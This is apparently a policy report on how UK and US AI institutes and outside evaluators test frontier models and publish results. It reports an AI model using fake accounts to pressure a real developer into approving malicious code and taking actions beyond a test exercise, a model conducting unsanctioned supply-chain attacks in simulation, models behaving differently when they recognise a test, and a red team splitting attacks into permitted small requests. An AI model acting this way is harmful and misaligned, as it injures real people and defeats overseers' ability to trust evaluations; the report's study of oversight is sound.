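An institute's tests come at the start of this process. The UK institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable at cyber-attacks as Claude Mythos Preview, and that it was the second model to complete a long simulated attack on a company's network. The main limitation, noted in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, is that the network had no active defences. These findings describe the model's capability, and OpenAI decides whether that capability crosses a threshold in its own framework for managing risk.

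The labs also produce most of the scores. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research organisation Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in that card, partly because they depended on Anthropic's internal testing software. A government test is therefore valuable even when it agrees with the lab's, since it may be the only second measurement.

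### Why the UK institute does not certify models

"We never endorse the safety of a particular AI model," staff of the UK's AI Security Institute wrote in the review of their first year. They described evaluation as a new science and regarded the companies as "ultimately responsible" for the safety of their models. The tests were meant to give governments evidence for deciding "if, when and how to intervene".

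There are other reasons to be cautious about certifying models, which the review does not spell out. When testers look for a dangerous ability and don't find it, the result applies only to the version they tested, with the tools and time they had. A certificate would extend that result to everything customers might do with the model for as long as it is on sale. The lab could also cite the certificate in its defence if someone later used the model in an attack. And because the institute has no power to stop a release, refusing a certificate would have no legal effect, while granting one would help the lab market the model.

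Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anybody could cleanly verify. She worries that the current talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Her argument applies less well to hacking, where a tester can at least see whether the model broke into the computer, though somebody still has to decide how much hacking ability is too much.

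Governments once seemed ready to help make that decision. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 28 international partners agreed that frontier models should not have certain capabilities without appropriate safeguards. Those capabilities included offensive abilities with chemical and biological weapons and the potential to evade human oversight. Later that year, the UK institute said it was working with industry, academia and other countries on specific thresholds. Anthropic's 2026 system cards still use thresholds that Anthropic set itself.

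The institute's refusal to certify models is sensible, but it leaves the lab as the only party that publicly says whether its model is safe. A lab can truthfully announce that the institute tested its model, and many readers will assume that the model passed. The institute could reduce this problem without certifying the model, for example by publishing an opinion on whether its results support the lab's claim that the model is below a given threshold.

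### Thresholds that the labs write

A lab that writes its own thresholds can also change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) updated the thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. Such revisions can be reasonable, since a threshold written before current models existed may turn out to be vague or to measure the wrong thing. But a company usually knows roughly where its current models stand when it revises a threshold, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the company was clarifying the threshold or changing it to suit itself.

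The lab also decides which results count. In one test, a version of Mythos 5.1 that had not learned to refuse requests ran a simulated influence campaign and scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2 harmful manipulation threshold". But Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test appeared saturated, meaning that models score too high on it for it to distinguish between them.

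The second reason is good, since a model that persuades simulated people may not persuade real ones. The first is weaker, because a score near the top of a saturated test can't show that the model is below the threshold, even though the test may be too easy to prove that the model is dangerous. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the result, since nobody could have objected otherwise.

Something similar happened when the company Trajectory Labs attacked the safeguards of Fable 5.1, the general-release version of the same model. Its testers spent about 74 hours, sent more than 6,500 requests and reported 11 "candidate breaks". Anthropic read the transcripts and decided that one involved only finding and patching a flaw, which its policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had split an attack into small requests that the policy also permits. Four of those ten sessions produced a working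 exploit, but only because a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps.

Anthropic expected that less capable models would have done as well without Fable's help. That may be right, and the testers found no universal jailbreak. But a criminal would not care whether each request complied with the policy. The same four exploits could be evidence that the safeguards worked, or that a patient attacker can get useful material from Fable 5.1 and assemble it elsewhere.

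Labs sometimes choose the stricter reading. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent questions on some risky topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. It tuned these safeguards conservatively, accepting that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) presents the safeguards and the release as the company's own decisions.

Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page for the system card, dates the suspension of both models to 12 June, three days after their release and following the government's export-control directive. The ban on foreign users covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, Simula reports, so the company shut the models down for everyone. The testing agreements leave the final judgement to the lab, but the government can therefore still override it under other American law. The testing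 institute is part of the Commerce Department, but a different part of the department held that power.

### What the system cards report about government tests

Anthropic's system cards show how government testing reaches the public when the lab is the publisher.

| Model and date of card | Government testing | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Red-teaming with the US institute, then CAISI | Biological risk |
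| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | The UK institute's tests on a cyber range (a simulated network) | Beside Anthropic's own cyber tests |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic left the UK institute out of testing before release | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Tests by the UK institute | Alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its makers intend |

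Even the section headings reflect who controls the interpretation. The section in the Opus 4.6 card is called "ASL-4 red teaming with the CAISI". ASL-4 is a level on Anthropic's own scale of risks and safeguards, so the card presents the officials' work as evidence about a threshold that the company set. The officials may have had different questions in mind, such as what the model would mean for an adversary's weapons programme, but a reader would not learn that from a system card.

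The cards are Anthropic's documents, and their summaries of outside tests can differ from the testers' own accounts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, is unusually open about how its passage in the Mythos 5.2 card was written. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text (METR, 2026). METR worked under an unpaid agreement, using API access (the standard way for outside software to send requests to a model) and some information from Anthropic.

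In that text, METR called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. Readers can take these as METR's real views because METR published the text under its own name, with an account of the editing. Neither institute seems to have published a comparable note about who writes its passages in the cards.

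Anthropic states in the Mythos 5.1 card that external evaluators' input contributes to its risk assessments and "to our launch decision-making", but gives no example there of a launch it delayed, restricted or cancelled because of that input. The card also records a change in one of Anthropic's risk assessments, and a test by the UK institute probably contributed to that change.

### Two accounts of the Mythos 5 incident

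On 4 August 2026 the UK institute published a report on Claude Mythos 5's misbehaviour in tests using a capture-the-flag challenge on a simulated network. The model had internet access, which the institute allowed by default in its cyber tests at the time, and ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

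The company and the institute then investigated separately and published their findings together on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines one main transcript in depth and then the other eight. According to XenoSpectrum, both reports found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models tested and that newer models behaved better. They disagreed about whether this was because Anthropic's training had improved or because the newer models could tell they were being tested.

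A model may behave well in a test because it was trained better or because it recognised the test. The effects of better training should carry over to real use at least in part, but good behaviour that depends on recognising a test might not.

Later evidence makes the second explanation hard to dismiss. Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2 with tools that read a model's internal activity, and found that in 43% of conversations the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, the 43% figure can't settle the dispute, because a model might notice a test and still behave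 as it would have anyway in most respects that matter for safety.

The joint publication let readers see that Anthropic and the institute disagreed. If Anthropic had published only a system card, it would have had no obligation to print the institute's explanation next to its own, and readers could easily have missed the disagreement.

The incident may also have affected the company's formal assessment of risk. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cyber evaluations, presumably including the institute's August report. Anthropic still released the model on 1 September, without giving the UK institute a chance to test it first. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays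 a Financial Times report that this exclusion caused concern in Whitehall.

### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

METR has not only tested a lab's models but also reviewed the lab's argument for drawing its conclusion from its evidence. Neither institute reviews such arguments in public.

The argument is in Anthropic's August Risk Report. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, describes the report as a 186-page document covering catastrophic risks from misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic divided its case on misalignment into eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe and pervasive misalignment it did not know about was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from several other kinds of misalignment. It concluded that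 the overall risk was low.

On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it arose.

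So METR accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the support for it. It agreed because it judged the model not capable enough to do great harm, a reason that weakens with each more capable model and will eventually stop applying. METR's summary of Mythos 5.2 reported a substantial step up in capability.

The reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the company had left out of the public version. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR (2026) disclosed that its earlier review, of a February report on sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, had also drawn on five passages that the public could not read.

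The October review was "relatively lightweight" and relied on the internal report alone, so the reviewers could find gaps in the argument but not evidence that the report had left out. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it made no redactions, and its feedback led to clearer wording and an improvement in method but did not change their conclusions. That is METR's own account, but if Anthropic had been using its veto to protect itself, it probably would not have let METR print the phrase "far from adequate".

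Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's, which allowed METR's next review to go further. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, looked at much of the same evidence as Anthropic and agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low. But it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research.

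Readers cannot easily judge which side was right. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. More access might therefore not have produced agreement.

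Anthropic faced the same threshold again with Mythos 5.2 and decided that the model had not crossed it. Mowshowitz objected strongly, citing METR's days-old estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. His objection did not affect the release, and the voluntary agreements would not have allowed an institute that agreed with him to do more than object.

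Outside review can still influence a lab. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one in May, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the update described. Correcting a company's reasoning is a smaller effect than changing a release, but METR is a nonprofit with no public authority, and its review suggests that a government institute could have a similar effect if it published opinions of this kind.

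### The NSA director's threshold

The American order of June 2026 removes a threshold from the labs' control, but only for cyber capabilities. The table compares the order with the voluntary agreements.

| Decision | Voluntary testing agreements | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the score | Whoever runs the test, an institute or the lab | Federal agencies, using a classified benchmark |
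| Setting the threshold | The lab | The agencies, with the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) making the determination |
| Applying it to a model | The lab | The director of the NSA |
| Release and safeguards | The lab | The lab, after up to 30 days of government access if it takes part |

The NSA does not sell the models it judges, so it lacks the labs' most obvious reason to set a threshold too high. But each arrangement has the weakness that a single party writes the standard and decides who has met it. The labs at least publish the wording of their thresholds, so METR and Mowshowitz can argue about it. When a threshold is classified, the only people outside the government who can argue about it are developers to whom agencies choose to show an assessment.

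The Federation of American Scientists made this objection in an October 2026 paper by Mingyan Liu. Liu argued that combining the two roles concentrates authority without outside validation, and that no other party with the right technical expertise is in a position to catch errors. Ordinary mistakes make this worth taking seriously. In 2024, faults in the testers' software initially made OpenAI's o1 look weaker than it was. A similar fault in the classified benchmark could make a dangerous model score below the threshold, and the developer, which would be the most likely to recognise the problem, might never see the result.

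Liu proposed that the Defense Department designate some federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors of the evaluation standards. The government sponsors these centres, and universities or nonprofit organisations run them. The candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres at MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. Their sponsorship agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money and have no stake in whether a particular model counts as "covered". Liu acknowledged that another layer of review would take time and resources, but thought this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff.

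The assessors might avoid most of the delay by checking the benchmark and the threshold before a model arrives, which would leave the 30 days for testing.

The proposal deals better with the labs' influence than with the NSA's. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already pays them. A centre that kept finding fault with the agency's benchmark would be criticising an important customer. Its engineers would probably still report a broken tool or a badly chosen task, since the agency would want to know, but they might be slower to report that the threshold was set at the wrong level.

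Under Liu's plan, cleared federal agencies would keep the final decision. The plan is based on FedRAMP, the programme for approving cloud services for government use, in which outside assessors examine a service and officials authorise it. There are good reasons to leave the final decision with officials. The right threshold depends partly on secrets, such as which weaknesses in government networks remain unrepaired and what foreign hackers can already do without the AI model. Officials, unlike a research centre, also answer to the president and Congress. And if the exact threshold became public, a developer could train a model to score just below it. These reasons support keeping the benchmark secret and leaving the decision to the government, but they do not require the same official to set the threshold and apply it.

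## Who decides what is published

A government's test results can reach the public in the institute's own report, as an anonymised or pooled figure, or in the lab's system card. No known agreement sets a deadline for releasing the results, so they stay private unless somebody decides to publish them.

| Route | Who writes it | Who can change or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The institute's own report | The institute | The institute, the government above it, possibly the lab |
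| Anonymised or pooled result | The institute | The same, though a lab has less reason to object |
| Passage in a system card | The lab, sometimes with the tester | The lab |
| Nothing | Nobody | Anyone who can stop the other three |

A lab's power over an institute's report is the least certain part of these arrangements. NIST's May 2026 announcement mentions sharing information with developers but does not specify who may edit or block a result, and the agreements are unpublished. Anthropic saw the institutes' initial findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet before it released the model in 2024, but this does not show that it could cut them. The labs may or may not have negotiated a veto like the one Anthropic had over METR's October review.

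Results for a single model can be published in several of these ways. In February 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 described biological red-teaming with the US institute, then called CAISI. In July, CAISI (2026) wrote that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking ability, so it had evidently tested Opus 4.6's hacking ability too. But CAISI does not seem to have published a report on Opus 4.6 itself, which leaves the public with Anthropic's account of the biological red-teaming and CAISI's one-line comparison.

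### British practice from 2024 to 2026

The UK institute published its first test results in May 2024, from an exercise it had run the month before on already publicly available models, which it anonymised. The tests covered cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous systems and safeguards. According to UK AISI's *Our fourth progress report* (2024), even basic jailbreaks worked against the models' safeguards. The institute also disclosed that it had tested a frontier model before deployment, but it did not name the model or give any results, and promised to "share more in due course".

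The progress report does not explain why the models are anonymous. They were already available, so a competent customer could have run similar tests and learned most of what naming them would have revealed. There is a sound security reason for anonymity, since a ranking of weak safeguards would show criminals which product to use. A less comfortable reason is that a public ranking would hardly have helped the institute persuade the leading labs to share their models before release. Most were still not doing so, according to Politico.

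UK AISI had evaluated 16 models by November 2024, but the list of publications in its *Updates on AISI's work* has no evaluation of a named model before that month. Its two joint reports with the American institute, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, then came out within 30 days of each other. For eleven months after that, no title or summary on the list mentions a model that the institute had tested. During those months the institute was still testing Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards by attacking them, and the public learned the details mainly from the two companies.

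The institute resumed publishing evaluations of named models on 26 November 2025, with alignment tests of three Claude models, one of them a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5. Three weeks later it published its first Frontier AI Trends Report, which drew on two years of evaluations to describe where AI development was heading. Pooling results lets an institute use findings that it can't or won't publish individually, because it can describe a trend across many models without giving a verdict on each. However, nobody can use a trend to check a lab's claims about a particular product.

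In 2026 UK AISI began to name models routinely in its published evaluations. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to a limited group of organisations. UK AISI published its evaluation the same month, when most readers could not test the model themselves, and called it "a step up over previous frontier models" in cyber-attacks. The institute's evaluation of GPT-5.5 followed within weeks.

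Some of the British institute's reports have been unwelcome to the labs. On 28 September the institute published its finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Four days earlier, Politico had reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute. The institute would probably have chosen a different week or title if it had been anxious to please the labs.

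Some results come out long after the tests. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. It put the gap for most of 2025 at six to ten months. UK AISI noted that it was also citing internal testing from 2025, so some of that year's unpublished work came out only in summer 2026, as background to a newer finding.

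The institute says it keeps some material secret because results can be sensitive and labs might prepare for its tests. These are good reasons to withhold tasks, prompts and some findings, such as the British biology results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They are weaker reasons to hide which model a result belongs to, which the institute had largely stopped doing by 2026. It still publishes its evaluations of partners' models after the lab has announced the model, so outsiders cannot use them to argue about whether the lab should release it.

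### What the American institute has published

NIST said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026. By then, CAISI had published at least five reports on named models, two on American models and three on Chinese ones. It later published at least three more, all on Chinese models. There may be others, because NIST's list of updates is incomplete.

| Published | Models | Developer | Weights at publication |
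|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Anthropic, US | Closed |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI, US | Closed |
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek, China | Open |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI, China | Open |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | Open |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China | Open |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with the UK) | Moonshot AI, China | Promised by 27 July |
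| After 14 August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | Open |

Five reports from more than 40 evaluations is less than one report for every eight evaluations. The published share could be even lower, because NIST gave the total in a paragraph about its agreements with developers and wrote of "more than 40 such evaluations". If it meant only evaluations under those agreements, the total excludes the Chinese models, and the public has seen reports on two of more than 40. The share could also be higher, because a single report can cover several evaluations, as the first DeepSeek report probably did.

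That report compared three DeepSeek models with models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. According to Longterm Wiki, the American models did better on most of them, and CAISI described security vulnerabilities and censorship in DeepSeek's models. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed and was about eight months behind the leading American models.

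Both reports are useful to a business deciding whether to build on a cheap Chinese model. They also helped American companies, because a government was publicly declaring their products better and safer. The measurements could still be honest, but the benefit to American companies makes the missing reports on their models more noticeable.

The reports on Chinese models do include scores for American ones, for comparison. CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking included scores for OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Opus 4 and gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. On Cybench, the public hacking test, GPT-5 solved 73.5%, gpt-oss 49.5%, Opus 4 46.9% and Kimi K2 Thinking 40.0%. Anthropic's closed model thus scored slightly below OpenAI's open-weight one on this test, but CAISI did not comment on that because the report was about Moonshot's model.

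By the following July, the results for American models were partly pooled. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It gives a figure of 28.5 steps for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", without naming them. The testers ran the American closed models with their system-level safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers can't do, so the labs had presumably cooperated. The labs may have wanted their names left out. But in April, UK AISI had published an average of 22 steps for Mythos Preview, by name, in what seems to have been the same simulated attack.

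### Whether CAISI published Chinese results more readily

CAISI published three reports on Chinese models and two on American ones, but whether it published Chinese results more readily also depends on how many models of each kind it tested. Suppose the total was exactly 40 evaluations, including those of Chinese models, and each report covered one evaluation. If 24 of the 40 were of Chinese models, CAISI published one in eight of its results for each country. If fewer were, it published Chinese results at a higher rate than American ones. It seems unlikely that 24 or more were of Chinese models, given that NIST announced the total while describing its work with American labs.

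The difference is larger if the count starts in June 2025, when CAISI was renamed. CAISI has no known report of its own on an American model from the eleven months between then and May 2026, so the rates would be unequal however the evaluations were divided.

The best innocent explanation is that the Chinese models had open weights. CAISI could download DeepSeek R1 without signing anything, so DeepSeek had no confidentiality clause to invoke, and anyone with the right hardware could repeat the tests. Some of the American models were unreleased, and a report on them would have exposed a company's plans. OpenAI could also fix ChatGPT Agent as soon as CAISI reported its flaws, but nobody can fix every downloaded copy of an open model, so a public warning may be the most useful thing a government can offer the model's users.

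Open weights don't fully explain which assessments are published. CAISI ran its benchmarks on gpt-oss, whose weights are also open, but seems to have published no separate report on it. It may have found the model less important, since the reports on Chinese models usually concern the strongest ones available. Kimi K3 is better evidence, because the two institutes published their assessment before Moonshot was due to release the weights, even though the way the model was hosted restricted them to a selection of cyber tests. The British institute has also repeatedly named closed American models, which suggests that an institute can publish on a closed model if the lab and the government are willing.

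A more direct explanation is that the administration asked for reports on Chinese models. Khanna (2026) quotes the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directed CAISI to "conduct research and, as appropriate, publish evaluations" of Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. The duties NIST now lists for the centre include assessing both American and adversary systems, but do not mention publishing the results for either. An office ordered to publish one kind of result, with no comparable order about the other, will naturally publish more of the first. CAISI therefore probably did favour publishing results on Chinese models, but that preference could have arisen without any lab asking for silence.

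### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials. The pause was to last while agencies implemented the executive order President Trump had signed a week earlier. CAISI was expected to continue its evaluations and share them inside the government.

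According to the Journal, the instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyber-attacks or biological weapons. The White House did not publish the instruction or publicly cite this concern as its reason. A spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal only that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" involving many agencies.

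Concern about Mythos is a plausible motive for the pause but does not fully explain it. The British evaluation of Mythos Preview had been public since April, and a pause in Washington could not withdraw it. The Journal also described the executive order as a win for Cairncross and for Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. Some officials thought the order gave a new group the work that CAISI was already doing. An agency that has just gained control of testing has an institutional reason to want its predecessor to stay quiet, even if its officials are sincerely worried about weapons.

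The halt had less effect on reports about American models than news coverage suggested. CAISI's last known report on an American model was from December 2024, 18 months before the halt. Officials may have stopped reports that were in preparation, but nobody outside the government has identified one. Reports on Chinese models either stopped only briefly or never stopped completely. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published it on 17 July, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out the following week.

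### The response of Congress

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected within weeks. In a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, Budd (2026) argued that open findings help later researchers and that CAISI's experts had become a trusted resource for the leading labs. He supported the National Security Agency's new role and wanted the agency to work alongside CAISI. He asked that CAISI continue its mission and that the administration allow it to publish its research "to the extent possible".

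Budd cited only two CAISI publications, the DeepSeek reports. One showed how Chinese models compared with American ones, and the other could help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. The July reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 addressed much of this concern about Chinese models but gave the public no new information about the safety of any particular American model. Budd's more general argument, that open findings help the whole field, applies equally to American models.

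In a letter of 3 August, Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly asked about the government's power to restrict models (U.S. Senate, 2026). Anthropic and the Commerce Department had spent 18 days privately negotiating the return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The senators feared that customers who could not predict the government's decisions would turn to Chinese models. The letter does not mention the publication halt.

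Some of the letter's nine questions still concern what outsiders can learn. The senators asked what public process and standards the administration uses to decide that a model is too risky, and whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking. They also asked how officials record the changes they request from a company, including informal requests, to comply with federal records and freedom of information laws. This last question matters because if an official makes a request by telephone and keeps no note, there is no record to publish. The senators wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

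Ten days later Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick why the government had blocked CAISI's assessment reports and why CAISI had reportedly removed documentation about its testing agreements. The deadline for a reply was 1 September.

Khanna also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, despite the Action Plan's instruction. The reports seem to support this. In December 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI's listed key findings for GLM-5.2 in July 2026 covered capability, safeguards and security but not censorship, and the Kimi K3 assessment covered only cyber-attacks.

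### The unpublished framework and the position in December

The White House was also keeping its new testing framework private. The executive order requires a classified benchmarking process, but it does not classify the framework for cooperation with the labs. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official who, when asked about this, said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

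Three sources told Axios the next day that the White House had no plan to release the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that the document was expected to cover confidentiality and nondisclosure when the government gets access to a model. If it does, written rules on what officials may disclose about a lab's model probably exist, but only the participants can read them.

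CBS News reported in September that the framework was still unpublished. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had asked in August for information about the framework, the companies taking part and the legal authority behind it. It had then sued Cairncross's office and three other federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but by early November Cairncross's office had declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

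Since the June instruction, the American centre, which had been renamed CAISSI by November, has published assessments of three Chinese models. In early December NIST's list also included draft guidance on uplift studies and a document on preparing for incidents during training and testing. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November therefore went too far in saying that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". However, the list shows no new assessment of an American model. There also seems to have been no public announcement that the June instruction has ended, so the centre may still be under orders not to publish on American models, or it may have returned to its earlier habit of not doing so.

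### Trade secrets, security and political convenience

Secrecy about a test can protect a company, the public or the government. Officials have an incentive to cite security whichever they are protecting, so it helps to work out what they would withhold in each case.

| Reason | What it would keep private | What it would leave public |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Unreleased models and the design of safeguards | Tests of open-weight models, most scores of released models, and the government's own rules |
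| Security | Dangerous details about any developer's model | Harmless findings, and usually the fact that a test took place |
| Political convenience | Findings that would embarrass the government or companies it favours | Findings that flatter them |

Trade secrets are a good explanation for silence about unreleased models, but not for silence about models already on sale. The British institute has published results for several of those models by name, apparently without giving away anything a competitor could use. Trade secrets also don't explain why the whole framework is secret. Government officials wrote it, and they could black out any details the labs supplied in confidence.

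Security explains the classified benchmark and the missing biology results, but it fits the pattern since June less well. A policy based purely on security should be at least as strict about open-weight models as about other models, since nobody can recall them. Yet CAISI reported that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow help with developing cyber exploits, and that Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. A criminal could use that information to choose a model, but publishing it was still reasonable because defenders need it. The same argument applies to American models that anyone can pay to use.

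An official might answer that the best American models are more dangerous, and that foreign governments would learn from detailed scores exactly how capable those models are. This is a fair reason to withhold some scores, but it would not justify withholding a list of the models tested, with each developer's name and the date.

Political convenience fits a policy of publishing the weaknesses of Chinese models and keeping quiet about American ones. That simple explanation fits less well with the disappearance of the censorship results, which would have made American products look good. Neither trade secrets nor security explains the disappearance. The administration may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, which would be another kind of political convenience. Or the office may have been too overstretched to keep running a test that nobody was pressing for. It had a small staff and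 no permanent leader, having lost two directors between April and July, and ABC News puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

The lawsuit could provide better evidence. To withhold a document, an agency has to rely on an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, which has separate exemptions for classified information, trade secrets and privileged internal discussions. Courts often require agencies to list the documents they withhold and the exemption claimed for each. If the agency withheld most of the framework as internal discussion, security would look like a weak explanation for its secrecy. An agency can claim an exemption too broadly, but it has to defend the claim to a judge.

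The most useful evidence about the June halt would be any reports that CAISI had finished or nearly finished by 9 June. The security explanation would be much stronger if officials held back only the reports with dangerous technical details, whichever country the model came from. That explanation would be hard to believe if they held back a harmless but unflattering report on an American model.

The week before the Journal's story, OpenAI called for CAISI to be strengthened. It and Anthropic could go further by stating publicly that they don't object to CAISI publishing its results on their released models, except for details that would help an attacker. The government could still refuse to publish, but it could no longer plausibly say it was protecting the companies' secrets.

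## Evaluations that labs pay for or help to write

Taxpayers fund the British and American institutes, but labs also put money and staff time into tests of their own models. A lab can commission a benchmark, pay an outside tester, supply free access or computing credits, or contribute to a research fund that a government runs. The lab's influence depends largely on how directly it supports the test itself.

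### What a lab's support can influence

A lab that commissions a benchmark can ask for a particular subject and level of difficulty before anyone writes a question. The contract sets who owns the questions, who may see the answers and when the public learns who paid. The lab cannot control how other companies' models score, but it may have had the questions for months while its rivals have seen none.

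A lab that pays a tester can decide which model the tester examines, for which risks and for how many days. It rarely buys a particular result, because nobody would trust a tester known for selling them. But the lab also decides whether to hire the tester again. A small firm that earns $600,000 of its $900,000 annual income from one lab (invented figures) could lose most of its income by writing an unwelcome report, even if the contract protects its right to write one.

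The amount of free access and computing credits a lab provides can change a model's score. If a lab gives a nonprofit 2 billion free tokens to test a model on 40 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each, each attempt can use 5 million tokens. The nonprofit would need 40 billion to match the 100 million per attempt that the UK institute allowed Claude Mythos Preview. Even a generous gift might therefore leave the model looking weaker than it is.

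A lab's donation to a government research fund has the least direct connection to any test, because officials run the fund and grant recipients may never examine the donor's models. The donor can still influence which subjects get funded. If it gives computing credits instead of cash, it may also influence which company's models are easiest for researchers to study.

Staff time from a lab has similar effects, because engineers who help write or repair test items learn what is in them. An institute therefore needs held-out tasks that the lab's engineers haven't seen. Open-source software from a lab, such as the Petri tool used in the UK institute's sabotage tests, is less of a worry because testers can read and change the code.

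### FrontierMath

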